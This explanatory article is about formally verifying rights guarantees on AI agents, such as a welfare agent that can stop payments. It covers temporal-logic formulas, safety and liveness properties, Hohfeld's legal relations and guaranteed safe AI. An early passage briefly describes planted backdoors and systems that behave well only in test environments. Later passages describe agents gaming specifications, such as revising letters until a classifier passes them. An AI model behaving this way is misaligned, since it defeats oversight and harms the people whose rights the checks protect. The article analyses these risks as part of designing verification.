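# Formal verification of rights-protecting constraints on AI behavior

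## What it means to prove a rights guarantee of an AI system

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a precisely written requirement. Chip designers rely on it routinely, and programmers use it to find bugs and security holes. Their requirements are mostly technical, for instance that a processor's memory caches stay consistent with one another. Human-rights law, by contrast, limits what a public authority may do to a person and requires the authority to take certain steps first, such as giving notice or holding a hearing. As authorities hand decisions to AI systems, researchers might be able to express some of these limits mathematically and then prove that an AI system will obey them.

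People most want such a proof when an AI system would hold real power. Some proposals describe a guardian AI, which would protect people's rights or the checks on public institutions. People living under a guardian would want a reason to trust it. Its own promises are weak evidence, since a language model can produce them whether or not they are true. Tests are better, but they can't reveal a failure that no tester triggers. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that users got round ChatGPT's precautions within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation. The paper also describes two worse cases. Someone may plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to find without the trigger, or a system may detect features peculiar to the test environment and behave well only there. In the second case, even after observing ten thousand lawful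 decisions, the public could infer very little about how the system would act unobserved.

Dalrymple and colleagues compare the situation to bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges that engineers built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison makes the AI case look somewhat better than it is, because bridge engineers had a physics of load and stress, and nobody has an equally good theory of how claimants, officials and software behave together.

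### An AI agent that can stop welfare payments

Suppose a welfare agency runs an AI agent, a language model that reads case files, compares them with income records and acts through software tools. It can write to claimants, ask for documents, refer a case to an official, and stop a payment. The agency's one rule for the agent is that no payment stops until the claimant has had notice with reasons, then 14 days to reply, and then a decision by a human official.

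The rule is invented and simpler than any real benefits statute, but its main elements appear in international human-rights law, which treats social security as a right and expects reasonable notice, timely information and legal recourse when an authority interferes with it. Someone who wins an appeal three months after their benefits were wrongly stopped may already have lost their home.

### The form of the claim

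Every claim of formal verification has the same form: system S, in environment E, satisfies specification φ. In symbols,

$$S \parallel E \models \varphi$$

where ∥ means "running together with" and ⊨ means "satisfies". Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe the three parts as the inputs to a verification tool. The tool returns yes or no. With a no it typically returns a counterexample, a run of the system that ends in a violation, and some tools attach a proof to a yes.

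S is a mathematical model of the system. For the welfare agency, S might cover the whole agent, including its neural network, or only the software that carries out the agent's instructions. E is a model of everything the system deals with: claimants who reply late or never, officials, the post, the calendar, and the income database. The specification φ is a mathematical statement of what the system must or must not do, which here would be the rule about notice, reply and decision.

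To see what "satisfies" means, take the notion of a trace, the ordered record of everything a system does in one run. One trace of the welfare agent might begin: notice with reasons sent on 1 March, reply received on 9 March, official's decision on 17 March, payment stopped on 18 March. Write Tr(S ∥ E) for the set of all traces that the system can produce in its environment, and P for the set of traces that conform to the rule. The claim is then a claim about sets:

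$$\mathrm{Tr}(S \parallel E) \subseteq P$$

The model of the environment need not be exact, as long as it includes every behaviour the real environment can show. Seshia and colleagues call a model that also includes extra behaviours over-approximate. If every trace in the model conforms to the rule, so does every trace in the real environment. An engineer who does not know how claimants will behave can therefore let the model claimants do anything, including sending forty replies in an hour. But this can produce false alarms, which are counterexamples that could never happen in reality. Seshia and colleagues expect so many of these for AI systems in open settings, such as a car in rush-hour traffic, that the method becomes useless there. An agency that handles forms and dates is easier to model than a city street, though it still involves people.

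A proof must cover every possible trace of a system, whereas testing covers only a sample. Even in routine software, a case file with sixty yes-or-no facts has 2⁶⁰ possible states, about 1.15 × 10¹⁸. At a million tests a second, trying each state once would take more than 36,000 years. A proof avoids this enumeration by reasoning about all the states together, often by induction. Suppose every instruction to stop a payment goes through an action gate, a piece of ordinary software that can refuse it. The argument then runs as follows.

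1. At the start no payment has stopped, so every stopped payment (there are none) has a notice, a 14-day wait and an official's decision behind it.
2. Take any state in which that statement is true, and any single step the system can take from there. If the step stops a payment, the gate has already checked for the notice, the wait and the decision. If it does anything else, it stops no payment and erases no record. Either way the statement is still true afterwards.
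3. So the statement is true after one step, after two, and after any number of steps, for any number of claimants.

The second step exposes bugs. For example, if a year-end batch job bypasses the gate by writing directly to the payments table, the second step fails, and the verification tool can show a sequence of events in which a payment stops unlawfully. A tester would find the same bug only if they thought to run the batch job.

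The proof gives certainty only about the model. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, warns that the results hold in the ideal model and that what they mean for reality depends on how well the model describes it. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) include this caveat in the theorem itself, which states that if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, then the behaviour satisfies certain requirements. A verified system can therefore go wrong in two ways.

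The proof's assumptions may be false. If every letter arrives in the model but the post loses one, the agent can follow its proven procedure and still stop payment to someone who never heard from it.

The requirement may also be wrong. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own container. It complies by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. In the welfare example, the formula might count any text in the "reasons" field as reasons, so an agent could comply by entering "outcome of review". The difference between what a specification says and what the right or rule behind it requires is the specification gap. Russell and colleagues distinguish verification ("Did I build the system right?") from validity ("Did I build the right system?"). They hold that no proof can settle validity,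 because notions like "beneficial" have no formal definition to prove anything against. Rights are slightly better defined, since statutes and judgments give them content, but that content is in prose and judges keep revising it.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The most developed proposal for bringing this kind of assurance to advanced AI is guaranteed safe AI, a name that Dalrymple and 16 co-authors gave in 2024 to a family of research programmes. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark are among the co-authors, as are several specialists in formal verification. On their definition, a guaranteed safe AI system is one that carries a quantitative safety guarantee, which three components produce together:

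- a safety specification, a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable;
- a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect people and things outside it;
- a verifier, the program that checks a proof, or computes a sound bound on the chance that the system violates the specification.

Under the definition, the specification should also encode the risks that society is prepared to accept, ideally after collective deliberation. The guarantee should hold relative to the world model, which should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and err towards including too much where possible.

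This closely fits the general form, with φ as the specification, E as the world model, and the verifier answering the question. The world model is the ambitious part. Without one, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, a verifier can handle only specifications about inputs and outputs, while people usually care about outcomes. For example, a specification that the agent sent a notice to the address on file concerns only an output. To prove the outcome that the claimant knew her payment was at risk, and why, the verifier would need a model of the post, the claimant's eyesight and first language, and perhaps whether she opens letters from the agency. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design among its research areas and describes formal world models as still challenging to construct. Whether anyone can build adequate ones for human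 affairs is disputed.

A "quantitative" guarantee can still permit rights violations. Dalrymple and colleagues accept a full proof, a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, or, in harder cases, an estimate of such a bound that improves with more computation. Suppose a verifier establishes that any given stop is unlawful with probability at most one in a million, and the agency stops two million payments a year. The guarantee then allows an average of up to two unlawful stops a year. An engineer would be very pleased with that rate, but a lawyer would object that each unlawful stop violates the rights of someone who never agreed to be treated as an acceptable error.

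Dalrymple and colleagues grade specifications on a scale from 0, where there is no specification, to 7, where the specification encodes everything that people might want in every context. The welfare rule would be at about level 3, which covers handwritten specifications of limited properties that a formal language can express fairly easily. Engineers already write specifications of this kind routinely for systems such as aircraft controllers and medical devices.

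*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies from 2022 to 2026 and found no system that gives formally grounded guarantees for a whole task performed by an agent built on a language model. It frames the problem much as above, as checking whether the execution trace of an agent's plan satisfies a property φ, and identifies the specification as the bottleneck. The field is young and much of the evidence is thin, often one or two studies in a narrow domain, so the finding does not prove that such guarantees are impossible.

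### Safety, liveness and comparisons between people

The kind of property φ expresses determines how to prove it and how a person could show that the system had violated it.

A safety property requires that something bad never happen, as in "no payment stops without an official's decision". Every trace that violates a safety property has a finite opening stretch that no continuation can repair. Once a payment has stopped without a decision, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. Tripakis (2019), in *Formal Specification*, a set of university lecture slides, describes a safety violation as having an error trace of finite length. The term is narrower than the everyday word and doesn't depend on how serious the harm is, so a rule that every envelope be blue is also a safety property. Dalrymple and colleagues use "safety" more loosely, for whichever specifications of correct behaviour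 matter most.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as "every appeal eventually gets an answer". No finite trace can violate this property, because every finite trace has some continuation in which the answer arrives. A pure liveness property therefore gives claimants only weak protection. A claimant who has waited nine years for a decision cannot show a violation, because the decision could still come.

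Safety properties have the opposite weakness. As the software newsletter Computer Things notes, a system that does nothing satisfies all of them, because it never does anything bad. A payment system that did nothing would therefore pass, even though it never paid anyone. Human-rights lawyers draw a roughly parallel distinction. *The obligation to respect human rights*, a short Council of Europe guide to the European Convention on Human Rights, separates negative obligations, which require the authorities to refrain from unjustified interference, from positive obligations, which require them to take active steps. Negative obligations tend to become safety properties and positive ones often need liveness, but the match is loose. For example, a rule that a warning must be sent before a payment is stopped requires an act but is still a safety property.

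Both kinds judge one trace at a time, and equality does not work that way. Take a claimant whose payment stops after a proper notice, a full 14 days and an official's decision. Nothing in her file is amiss. The wrong appears only beside another file, identical except for the claimant's religion, in which the payment went on. "Two people who differ only in religion are treated alike" is a hyperproperty, a property that compares several traces. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, gave the idea its general form. A trace property is a set of traces, and a system has the property if all its traces lie inside the set. A hyperproperty is a set of such sets, and a system has it if the system's complete set of traces is one of the members:

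$$\mathrm{Tr}(S \parallel E) \in H$$

"Hyperproperties" gives examples from computing of requirements that cannot be checked one execution at a time, such as rules on the flow of secret information and service-level agreements. Similarly, a claimant can show from her own file that she received no notice, but to show unequal treatment she also needs someone else's file, or a proof that covers every pair of files.

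### The trusted base

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a proof to hold in reality but that the proof does not establish. In the welfare example, it includes the clock that counts the 14 days.

The proof checker, one part of the trusted base, can be very small. Finding a proof may take enormous effort, but checking one is mechanical, and Dalrymple and colleagues observe that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough. People then need to understand only the checker, even if the AI system and the proof are too large for anyone to read. The rest of the trusted base is harder to secure. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, and even seL4, an operating-system kernel with a well-known proof, depends on its processor behaving as the makers describe. More generally, Russell and colleagues note that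 verification is only as strong as the assumptions beneath the specification.

A failure of the trusted base is easily confused with a specification gap, but the two need different remedies. Suppose the record shows that an official approved the stop. If someone forged the entry, the trusted base has failed, and the agency needs better authentication. If a real official clicked "approve" on three hundred cases in ten minutes, the record is genuine and satisfies the formula. The specification gap is that the formula counts a click as a decision, so someone has to rewrite the formula.

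### Absolute rights, qualified rights and procedural guarantees

Human-rights law has its own classification, independent of the mathematical one. The Council of Europe, the organisation of states behind the European Convention, classifies rights by whether an authority may weigh them against other interests. An authority may limit a qualified right, such as the right to private and family life in Article 8, for a lawful and proportionate reason, to protect another person's rights or the public interest. An unqualified right can't be balanced against other people's needs or the public interest, though the Convention may attach specific exceptions to it, as it does to the right to liberty in Article 5. An unqualified right with no exceptions, such as freedom from torture in Article 3, is absolute.

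An absolute right has the form "never X", and an unqualified right with exceptions has the form "never X, unless one of these listed grounds applies". Both resemble safety properties, provided that someone can define X precisely, which is hard for a term like "degrading treatment". A qualified right has the form "X only if the reason is lawful and the interference proportionate". The difficulty here is in the predicate, the basic statement that is true or false of a case. A clerk can check from the file whether notice was given, but people litigate for years over whether an interference was proportionate.

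A procedural guarantee is a right to steps that must be taken before or after a decision: notice, reasons, a hearing, an appeal. It can be written as "X only after A, then B, then C", which specifies the order of events in a trace. The Council of Europe's framework convention on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy and the rule of law applies guarantees of this kind to AI. According to its *Explanatory Report* (2024), where an AI system takes or substantially informs decisions that affect human rights, the guarantees should include human oversight, such as review by a person before or after the decision. Where appropriate, the system should also have built-in operational constraints that it cannot override, and the people who oversee it should have the competence, training and authority to do so. An engineer could hope to prove that the constraints hold, but the overseers' competence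 depends on hiring and training.

The drafters also want affected people to get information clear and meaningful enough to use in challenging the decision. A letter with some text under the heading "reasons" is not enough to meet that standard. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that the treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and that only the European Union had deposited one by September 2026. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan had signed, which obliges them not to defeat the treaty's purpose but does not yet make them parties to it.

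The rule for the welfare agent is a purely procedural guarantee. An official who waits the 14 days, reads the claimant's reply and then misjudges her income has still followed the rule. The claimant has good grounds for appeal, and a proof that the system follows the rule would not refute them.

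## Which rights and procedural guarantees can be stated as formal properties

Hungarian citizens have a right to know what assets their members of parliament have declared, and a right to know what their local representatives have declared. Markovich, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2026), in *Understanding Privacy By Formalizing It*, point out that these are different rights. Members of parliament must submit their declarations for publication whether or not anybody asks, whereas local representatives must do so only if a citizen asks. Software that published both kinds of declaration would therefore need a separate specification for each.

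In 1913 the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld complained that lawyers used the word "right" for four different legal relations: claims, liberties (which he called "privileges"), powers and immunities. Each puts a different requirement on an AI system, so it makes sense to work out which of them a guarantee contains before writing any formula.

### Claims, liberties, powers and immunities

Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, write such relations in a "see to it that" logic, one of a family that philosophers developed for statements about who brings something about. In their notation, [b]p means that b sees to it that p, O_b means that b ought to, X means "at the next moment" and ◇ means "it is possible that". For two parties a and b, the relations look like this:

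$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{claim of } a \text{ against } b: &\quad O_b[b]\,p\\
\text{liberty of } a: &\quad \neg O_a[a]\,\neg p\\
\text{power of } a: &\quad \Diamond[a]X\varphi\\
\text{immunity of } a \text{ against } b: &\quad \neg\Diamond[b]X\varphi
\end{aligned}
$$

The formula for immunity just denies that b has a power, with φ standing for some change in a's legal position.

A claim held by one party is a duty owed by another, so if a claimant has a claim to notice, the agency has a duty to send it. *The Order of Physical Law* (2025) defines claim, duty, liberty and the absence of a claim in terms of one another. A specification language therefore needs to start from only one of them, and duty is the natural choice. The AI agent has no legal duties of its own, so its specification has to describe what the agent must do, and must not do, for the agency to meet its duties.

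*Anchoring Distributed Agency* (2018) gives duties that protect property and bodily integrity as examples of duties that fall on everyone. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019) uses this idea to define a right in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Under this definition, a person has a right to something exactly when every individual ought not to interfere with it. An automatic search found a model in which all the theory's axioms hold, so they do not contradict one another. However, the model contains only one individual, so it is little evidence about duties between people.

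A liberty is only the absence of a duty. The claimant is at liberty to criticise the agency in a newspaper, meaning that she has no duty to keep quiet. By itself, this liberty requires nothing of the AI agent, which could stop payments to everyone who complains without imposing a duty of silence on anyone. Markovich and colleagues treat a bare freedom as a weak permission that needs protection, classically an immunity, so that nobody else can take the freedom away. An engineer formalising free expression should therefore look for the claims and immunities around the liberty, such as a claim that the agency not penalise people for what they publish.

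A power is the ability to change legal relations by some act. A claimant who files an appeal, for instance, puts the agency under a duty to decide it. Powers are awkward to verify because the formula states that such an act is available to her. If she never appealed, her trace looks the same whether or not the appeals page was working. "She could have appealed" is a statement about other traces that begin like hers, so it is a hyperproperty. Engineers can replace it with a rule about single traces, such as that the system registers every appeal as soon as a claimant submits it. That rule is much easier to prove, but it does not protect a claimant who could not find the form.

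An immunity translates most directly into a formal property, namely that no action of the system changes a given status. Suppose the welfare agent may stop a payment but must never change whether the claimant counts as a resident. To prove this, one shows that none of the agent's possible actions changes the residence record. The proof is short if the software gives the agent no way to write to that record.

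Rong and Ding acknowledge, however, that ◇ in their logic stands for physical possibility, whereas Hohfeld distinguished the legal power to bring about an effect from the physical power to act. An agent with no authority to cancel someone's residence might still overwrite the database. The cancellation would be legally void, but officials might still act on it for months. A specification that protects people should therefore rule out the physical act.

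Most human rights combine several of these relations. The right to appeal contains at least a power to file, a claim to a decision, and an immunity against the agency closing the appeal route. Markovich and colleagues add that a breach of a claim creates a new claim to have the courts enforce the original one.

Such a logic can help find contradictions. A records rule might require the agency to keep a file for five years while a privacy rule requires it to delete the file on request, and nobody might notice the conflict until a request arrives. Rong and Ding prove that their logic is decidable, so a mechanical procedure can always determine whether a set of formulas is consistent. The procedure may be too slow to use, since they cite a proof that the worst case for a close relative of the logic takes doubly exponential time. They also leave out whom a duty is owed to, because they have no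 rule for adding up duties to different people. Markovich and colleagues keep that information but postpone the question of exceptions, which matters a great deal for qualified rights.

### Three tests to apply before writing a formula

Hohfeld's relations give the legal form of a guarantee. Whether anyone can turn it into a useful specification depends on three further questions.

Whether a duty can be stated as a formal property depends partly on whether the software can observe the event that triggers it. The agent's own log records an instruction to stop a payment, but not the claimant's eviction two months later. A duty that begins with the eviction would need a report from outside or a world model that predicts it.

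To test whether people agree on when each predicate is true, one could have two lawyers separately review the same twenty closed files and count how often they disagree. They should agree every time on whether the agency sent a letter, but much less often on whether the letter explained anything. Where they disagree, someone with authority, not the engineer alone, has to choose a definition.

When a duty must be weighed against other interests, a formula can require that an authorised person did the weighing and recorded the result, but it doesn't show that the result was right. Even a qualified right may have a core that other interests cannot outweigh. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) note in *Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act and Fundamental Right Protection* that, under Article 52(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, any limitation must be proportionate and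 respect the essence of the right. That essence would make a good formal constraint if people could agree where it begins.

The table applies the tests to ten guarantees. The answers are judgements about typical legal systems, and a particular statute could change several of them.

| Guarantee | Can the software observe the trigger? | Do people agree on the predicates? | Does it hold without weighing? | Class of property |
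|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before a payment stops | Yes | On "sent", yes; on "understood", no | Yes | Safety |
| Reasons | Yes | On "some text", yes; on "adequate", no | Yes | Safety |
| Human decision | Yes | On "approved", yes; on "considered", no | Yes | Safety |
| Access to appeal | Yes, once someone files | Mostly | Mostly | Liveness without a deadline, safety with one |
| Judicial authorisation before detention | An order to detain, yes; detention in fact, not always | Mostly | Yes, apart from listed exceptions | Safety |
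| Record-keeping | Yes | Yes | Mostly; privacy law may require deletion | Safety |
| Non-discrimination | Not from one file | No | Often not | Hyperproperty |
| Privacy | A database query, yes; an inference, rarely | No | No | Safety for access, hyperproperty for inference |
| Free expression | A deleted post, yes; a post nobody dared to write, no | No | No | Safety, once someone has done the weighing |
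| Freedom from torture | Rarely | Not at the edges | Yes | Safety |

Procedural guarantees do well on the agreement test because they concern steps that an authority takes with its own records. But several of them pass only in a weaker form. For example, "the agency sent a letter" works as a predicate, but the right to notice requires more than that. The specification gap arises when someone chooses the version that is easy to check, before any logic is written.

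Judicial authorisation varies more than the table suggests. In many countries the police may arrest someone first but must bring them before a judge soon afterwards. The guarantee is then a deadline rather than a rule about the order of events, though it is still a safety property.

Record-keeping is probably the first guarantee in the table to prove, since a missing log entry can hide a violation of any of the others. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) lists the duties that Article 26 of the EU's AI Act already places on organisations that deploy high-risk systems. These include keeping logs for a specified period, informing the people concerned, and obtaining authorisation before using certain systems in criminal investigations. Those three duties would pass the tests fairly well.

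The guarantees that are easy to state as formal properties are only a small part of what the law protects. The preamble to the AI Act names 17 rights, which Lewis and colleagues match to 23 articles of the Charter. They describe experience in testing products for conformity with fundamental rights as extremely rare, so a manufacturer would have few established methods to copy.

### Freedom from torture: an absolute rule with an unclear predicate

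Freedom from torture is an absolute right, so it has the simple form "never X", but X is hard to define. The UN Convention against Torture defines torture as intentionally inflicting severe physical or mental pain or suffering, with an official's involvement, for a purpose such as punishment or obtaining a confession. A prison's database has no field for severity or purpose. Article 3 of the European Convention also prohibits inhuman and degrading treatment, and courts decide case by case how severe the treatment must be to qualify.

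An engineer might specify that an AI system assigning prisoners to cells must never keep anyone in solitary confinement for more than 15 days in a row, the limit in the UN's Nelson Mandela Rules. This is a straightforward safety property, and the prison already records the data needed to check it. But it is only a proxy for the right it is meant to protect. Ten days may be degrading for a prisoner with a serious psychiatric illness. And a system under pressure to keep certain prisoners apart could repeatedly move one of them out on day 15 and back on day 16 without ever violating the formula. Dalrymple and colleagues warn of this effect, known as Goodhart's law, in which a measure that tracks harm well in ordinary conditions may stop tracking it when a system optimises for the measure.

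They also discuss conservative predicates, which are sufficient but not necessary for safety. A conservative rule for the prison would be that the system never assigns anyone to solitary confinement and leaves every such placement to an official. This prevents the system from making lawful placements as well as unlawful ones, which seems reasonable for protecting an absolute right. But an official could still order an unlawful placement, and the engineer would need similar rules for medical care, transfers, food and whatever else the system controls.

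### Why an appeal needs a deadline

A bare duty to hear appeals "eventually" has the opposite problem. Everyone can agree whether an official has decided an appeal, yet the rule forbids no finite delay. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, list the same pattern among their examples under the name "guaranteed service": a system eventually satisfies every request it receives. Their definition of a liveness property L puts into symbols the fact that no finite trace can violate it:

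$$\forall \alpha \in \Sigma^{*}\;\; \exists \beta \in \Sigma^{\omega}:\;\; \alpha\beta \in L$$

Here α is any trace in Σ*, the set of all finite traces, and β is a continuation in Σ^ω, the set of all infinite traces.

Now consider a single appeal, fix a number of days N, and let L_N be the set of traces in which a decision follows within N days of the filing. Once a trace has gone past day N without a decision, no continuation can repair it, so L_N is a safety property. "Eventually" is what remains when nobody chooses N:

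$$L = L_1 \cup L_2 \cup L_3 \cup \dots$$

Every set on the right is a safety property, but their infinite union is not. Similarly, a right to a decision "within a reasonable time" cannot be stated as a safety property until a statute or a court sets a specific time limit.

The deadline also prevents a system from complying by doing nothing, because an idle system violates it as soon as the date passes. On day N + 1, the claimant can prove the violation from her own file.

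A safety property can also be proved by step-by-step induction, as in the proof about the action gate. Alpern and Schneider explain that a liveness property needs a well-foundedness argument instead, which typically relies on a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever. For an appeal, that quantity could be the number of appeals ahead of it in the queue, unless urgent cases can keep being placed ahead of it.

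It may still be impossible to prove that a deadline will be met, because officials decide appeals and the software cannot make them decide on time. The agency can work around this by attaching a consequence that the software does control, such as resuming the payment if there is no decision by day 90. It could go further and continue the payment until an official decides the appeal. Alpern and Schneider analyse "until" as a safety property combined with a liveness property, and they prove that every property can be split this way. Here, the safety part is that the payment does not stop before the decision, and the liveness part is that the decision eventually comes. The safety part alone protects the claimant quite well, because the agency has to keep paying during any delay.

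### Fundamental rights as Boolean combinations

Ferrigno and colleagues propose a much more compact representation. They suggest that fundamental rights in general are Boolean combinations (statements joined by "and", "or" and "not") of basic rights, of the obligations that protect them, and of powers in Hohfeld's sense. Then, for simplicity, they keep only the basic rights. Their example is privacy:

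$$\text{privacy} \leftrightarrow \text{data protection} \wedge \text{autonomy} \wedge \text{confidentiality} \wedge \text{dignity} \wedge \text{control}$$

The formula is useful as a checklist, because someone reviewing a system for privacy is less likely to forget confidentiality if it has its own line. As a specification, it replaces the problem of defining privacy with the problem of defining each component, and two lawyers who disagree about privacy will probably disagree about dignity too. Privacy is also true in only one of the 32 possible combinations of the five components' truth values, so a single misdirected letter and mass surveillance both simply make it false.

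The simplified model does not represent time. If the welfare rule is written in the same style, as notice and waiting period and human decision, an agency satisfies it even if it stopped the payment first and completed all three steps afterwards. The model also omits powers, so it cannot represent the claimant's ability to start an appeal. It treats non-discrimination as another true-or-false condition, although non-discrimination depends on comparing one person's treatment with another's.

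The model also leaves out absolute rights. Ferrigno and colleagues take as a premise that rights "are not absolute", and this shapes the score they suggest for choosing where to deploy a system. Each deployment scenario has a ranked list of rights, and a right in place x on a list of y rights has weight y/x. The score adds the weights of the rights that the scenario adopts and subtracts the weights of those that it demotes (hinders from being realised). The design with the least legal risk is the set of scenarios with the highest total.

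Suppose five rights are relevant in a scenario and freedom from torture comes first. The scenario demotes it and adopts the other four, which do not conflict with one another. The score is

$$\left(\tfrac{5}{2}+\tfrac{5}{3}+\tfrac{5}{4}+\tfrac{5}{5}\right)-\tfrac{5}{1}\approx 6.42-5=1.42$$

The scenario adds to the total, so the procedure keeps it. An easy fix is to discard every scenario that violates an absolute right before calculating any scores. Ferrigno and colleagues outline the scheme informally and leave a complete formal model to later work. They intended the scheme for risk assessment, which allows more approximation than proof does.

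### Placing the guarantees on the ladder of specifications

Dalrymple and colleagues grade specifications on an eight-level scale. A specification at a higher level would provide more safety if implemented successfully. The examples here apply the scale to the guarantees in the earlier table.

| Level | Kind of specification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The agency switches the agent on and hopes |
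| 1 | Human judges rate the system by intuition | Officials read a sample of letters and say whether they seem fair |
| 2 | Natural language, which a black-box AI interprets | An instruction never to degrade anyone |
| 3 | Handwritten formal rules for limited properties | Notice sent, official's approval recorded, judge's order on file, appeal decided in 90 days, log entry written |
| 4 | Logic at the top, with neural networks supplying some predicates | No payment stops unless a classifier rates the reasons as adequate |
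| 5 | Formal parts that an AI writes and people audit | Definitions of interference with private life that an AI drafts from case law and lawyers check |
| 6 | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive properties | Non-discrimination or freedom from torture as a whole |
| 7 | Everything that people might want, in every context | None of the ten needs this |

A right's place on the ladder depends little on its legal importance. The absolute prohibition of torture needs level 6, but an instruction in a language model's prompt provides only level 2. Keeping a log is at level 3. A single right can also span several levels. In privacy, a rule about which staff may open a file is at level 3, while a rule about what the system may infer from the file is at level 4 or 5. Free expression reaches level 4 if a classifier is used to determine which posts count as incitement. Non-discrimination drops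 to level 3 once one fairness measure is chosen, but the proof then covers only that measure.

Level 4 is appealing for predicates like "adequate reasons", because a neural network can learn them from examples even though nobody has managed to define them. A proof at this level covers only the logic around the network. It can establish that no payment stops unless the classifier approved the letter, but not that the classifier was right. If the welfare agent writes the letters and revises each one until it passes, Goodhart's law applies again, and the classifier may approve letters that confuse the claimant.

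Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that a whole system can be easier to specify than its parts. Nobody has a formal definition of correct object recognition for a self-driving car, but engineers can define a collision. Similarly, the welfare agency cannot formally define a correct reading of a claimant's income records, but it can specify that the agent must not stop a payment before an official has decided, however it reads the records.

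## Writing a procedural guarantee as a formula

The welfare agency's rule requires notice, a 14-day wait and an official's decision, in that order, before a payment stops. Temporal logic can express the order and the wait with a few operators that refer to other points in the same trace.

### From the rule to the formula

Treat a trace as a list of dated entries, each recording one or more things that happened. The predicate *notice* is true at an entry if the agency sent notice then, and *decision* and *stop* work in the same way. The operators are:

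- "always φ": φ is true at every entry in the trace;
- "previously φ": φ was true at the entry just before this one;
- "once φ": φ is true at this entry or was true at some earlier one;
- "once≥14 φ": φ was true at some entry at least 14 days before this one.

"Previously" is easy to misuse. In everyday English, an official who "previously approved" something may have done so last year. In temporal logic, as Hublet, Nevatia and Schneider (2026), in *Policy Change for Treelike Monitors*, define it, the operator looks back exactly one entry. If the rule required that "previously" an official decided, the agent could make a lawful stop count as a violation just by opening the file in between. The rule needs "once". But "once" includes the current entry, as the documentation of the monitoring tool *Reelay* (2026) points out, so it would accept a decision that the agency logged in the same entry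 as the stop. Putting the two operators together, as "previously once", means "at some strictly earlier entry":

$$\text{always}\;\big(\text{stop} \rightarrow \text{previously once}\;\text{decision}\big)$$

This version has an obvious flaw. An official's decision about one claimant would allow the agent to stop everyone's payments. Each predicate therefore needs to name a case c, and the formula has to hold for all cases. The notice and the waiting period complete it:

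$$\text{always}\;\forall c:\;\text{stop}(c) \rightarrow \text{previously once}\,\big(\text{decision}(c) \wedge \text{once}_{\geq 14}\,\text{notice}(c)\big)$$

The formula means that whenever payment stops in case c, there was an earlier human decision in case c, and notice in case c came at least 14 days before that decision. The notice is inside the bracket so that the 14 days count back from the decision rather than from the date payment stops.

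Here are three traces for the same claimant.

| Trace | Notice | Decision | Payment stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 March | 17 March | 18 March | Conforms |
| B | 1 March | 12 March | 18 March | Violates the formula |
| C | 1 March | 17 March | 16 March | Violates the formula |

In trace A, *stop* is true only on 18 March, so the formula imposes a requirement only at that entry. There must be an earlier entry with a decision and a sufficiently old notice. The entry of 17 March qualifies because the notice went out 16 days before.

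In trace B, the only decision came 11 days after the notice, so no entry makes the bracket true. A formula that counted from the stop rather than from the decision would have accepted this trace, because the payment stopped 17 days after the notice. The claimant could have posted her reply on day 13, within her time limit but two days after the official had decided.

In trace C, the formula is already false on 16 March, because nobody has made a decision yet. The official's approval the next day cannot make it true.

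The unit of time also matters. Hublet and colleagues distinguish discrete time, which counts in whole units, from real time, which allows fractions. If the agency sends notice at 4 p.m. on 1 March and an official decides at 9 a.m. on 15 March, 14 calendar days have passed but only 13 days and 17 hours. Statutes usually have their own conventions for counting days, which the engineer should copy.

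All the operators inside "always" refer only to the past, so the formula suits an action gate. When the agent tries to stop a payment, everything the gate needs to check has already happened. For each case, the gate needs to store only the date of the earliest notice and whether an official has made a decision at least 14 days after it. The gate can enforce the formula exactly as written, but the formula has loopholes. For example, an old decision can justify a second stop years later.

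Software for checking such formulas already exists. *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) describes a program that checks a log step by step against formulas in metric first-order temporal logic, which can express both time limits and "for all cases". *Maris* (2025), a system that enforces privacy policies on groups of cooperating AI agents, runs MonPoly on the agents' actions. If MonPoly reports a violation, Maris triggers whatever enforcement the policy's author has configured. One of its example policies requires a certain search of patient records to have taken place within the last 3,600 seconds. The welfare rule instead requires a minimum time to have passed since a step.

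Changing a rule later can require information that the monitor has not stored. If a deadline for notifying people falls from 30 days to 15, Hublet and colleagues show that a monitor can always switch to the new rule using only what it has stored. The welfare formula does not always allow this. For example, parliament might cut the reply period from 14 days to 10 when there are two open cases in which notice went out 20 days ago. An official decided the first on day 12, and nobody has decided the second. The gate has stored an old notice and no valid decision for both, since a decision on day 12 was premature under the old rule. The new formula allows payment to stop only in the first case, so the gate would have to consult the full log to tell them apart. Parliament might also object to a change that retroactively validates a premature decision.

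### The hearing in Goldberg v. Kelly

The best-known American case on stopping welfare payments is the Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York City sent the claimant a letter with reasons and gave her seven days to request a review, for which she could submit a written statement. If a senior official then confirmed the decision, payments stopped immediately, and she could appear in person only at a later hearing. The Court held that this violated the constitutional right to due process because a person entitled to welfare may have nothing to live on while she waits.

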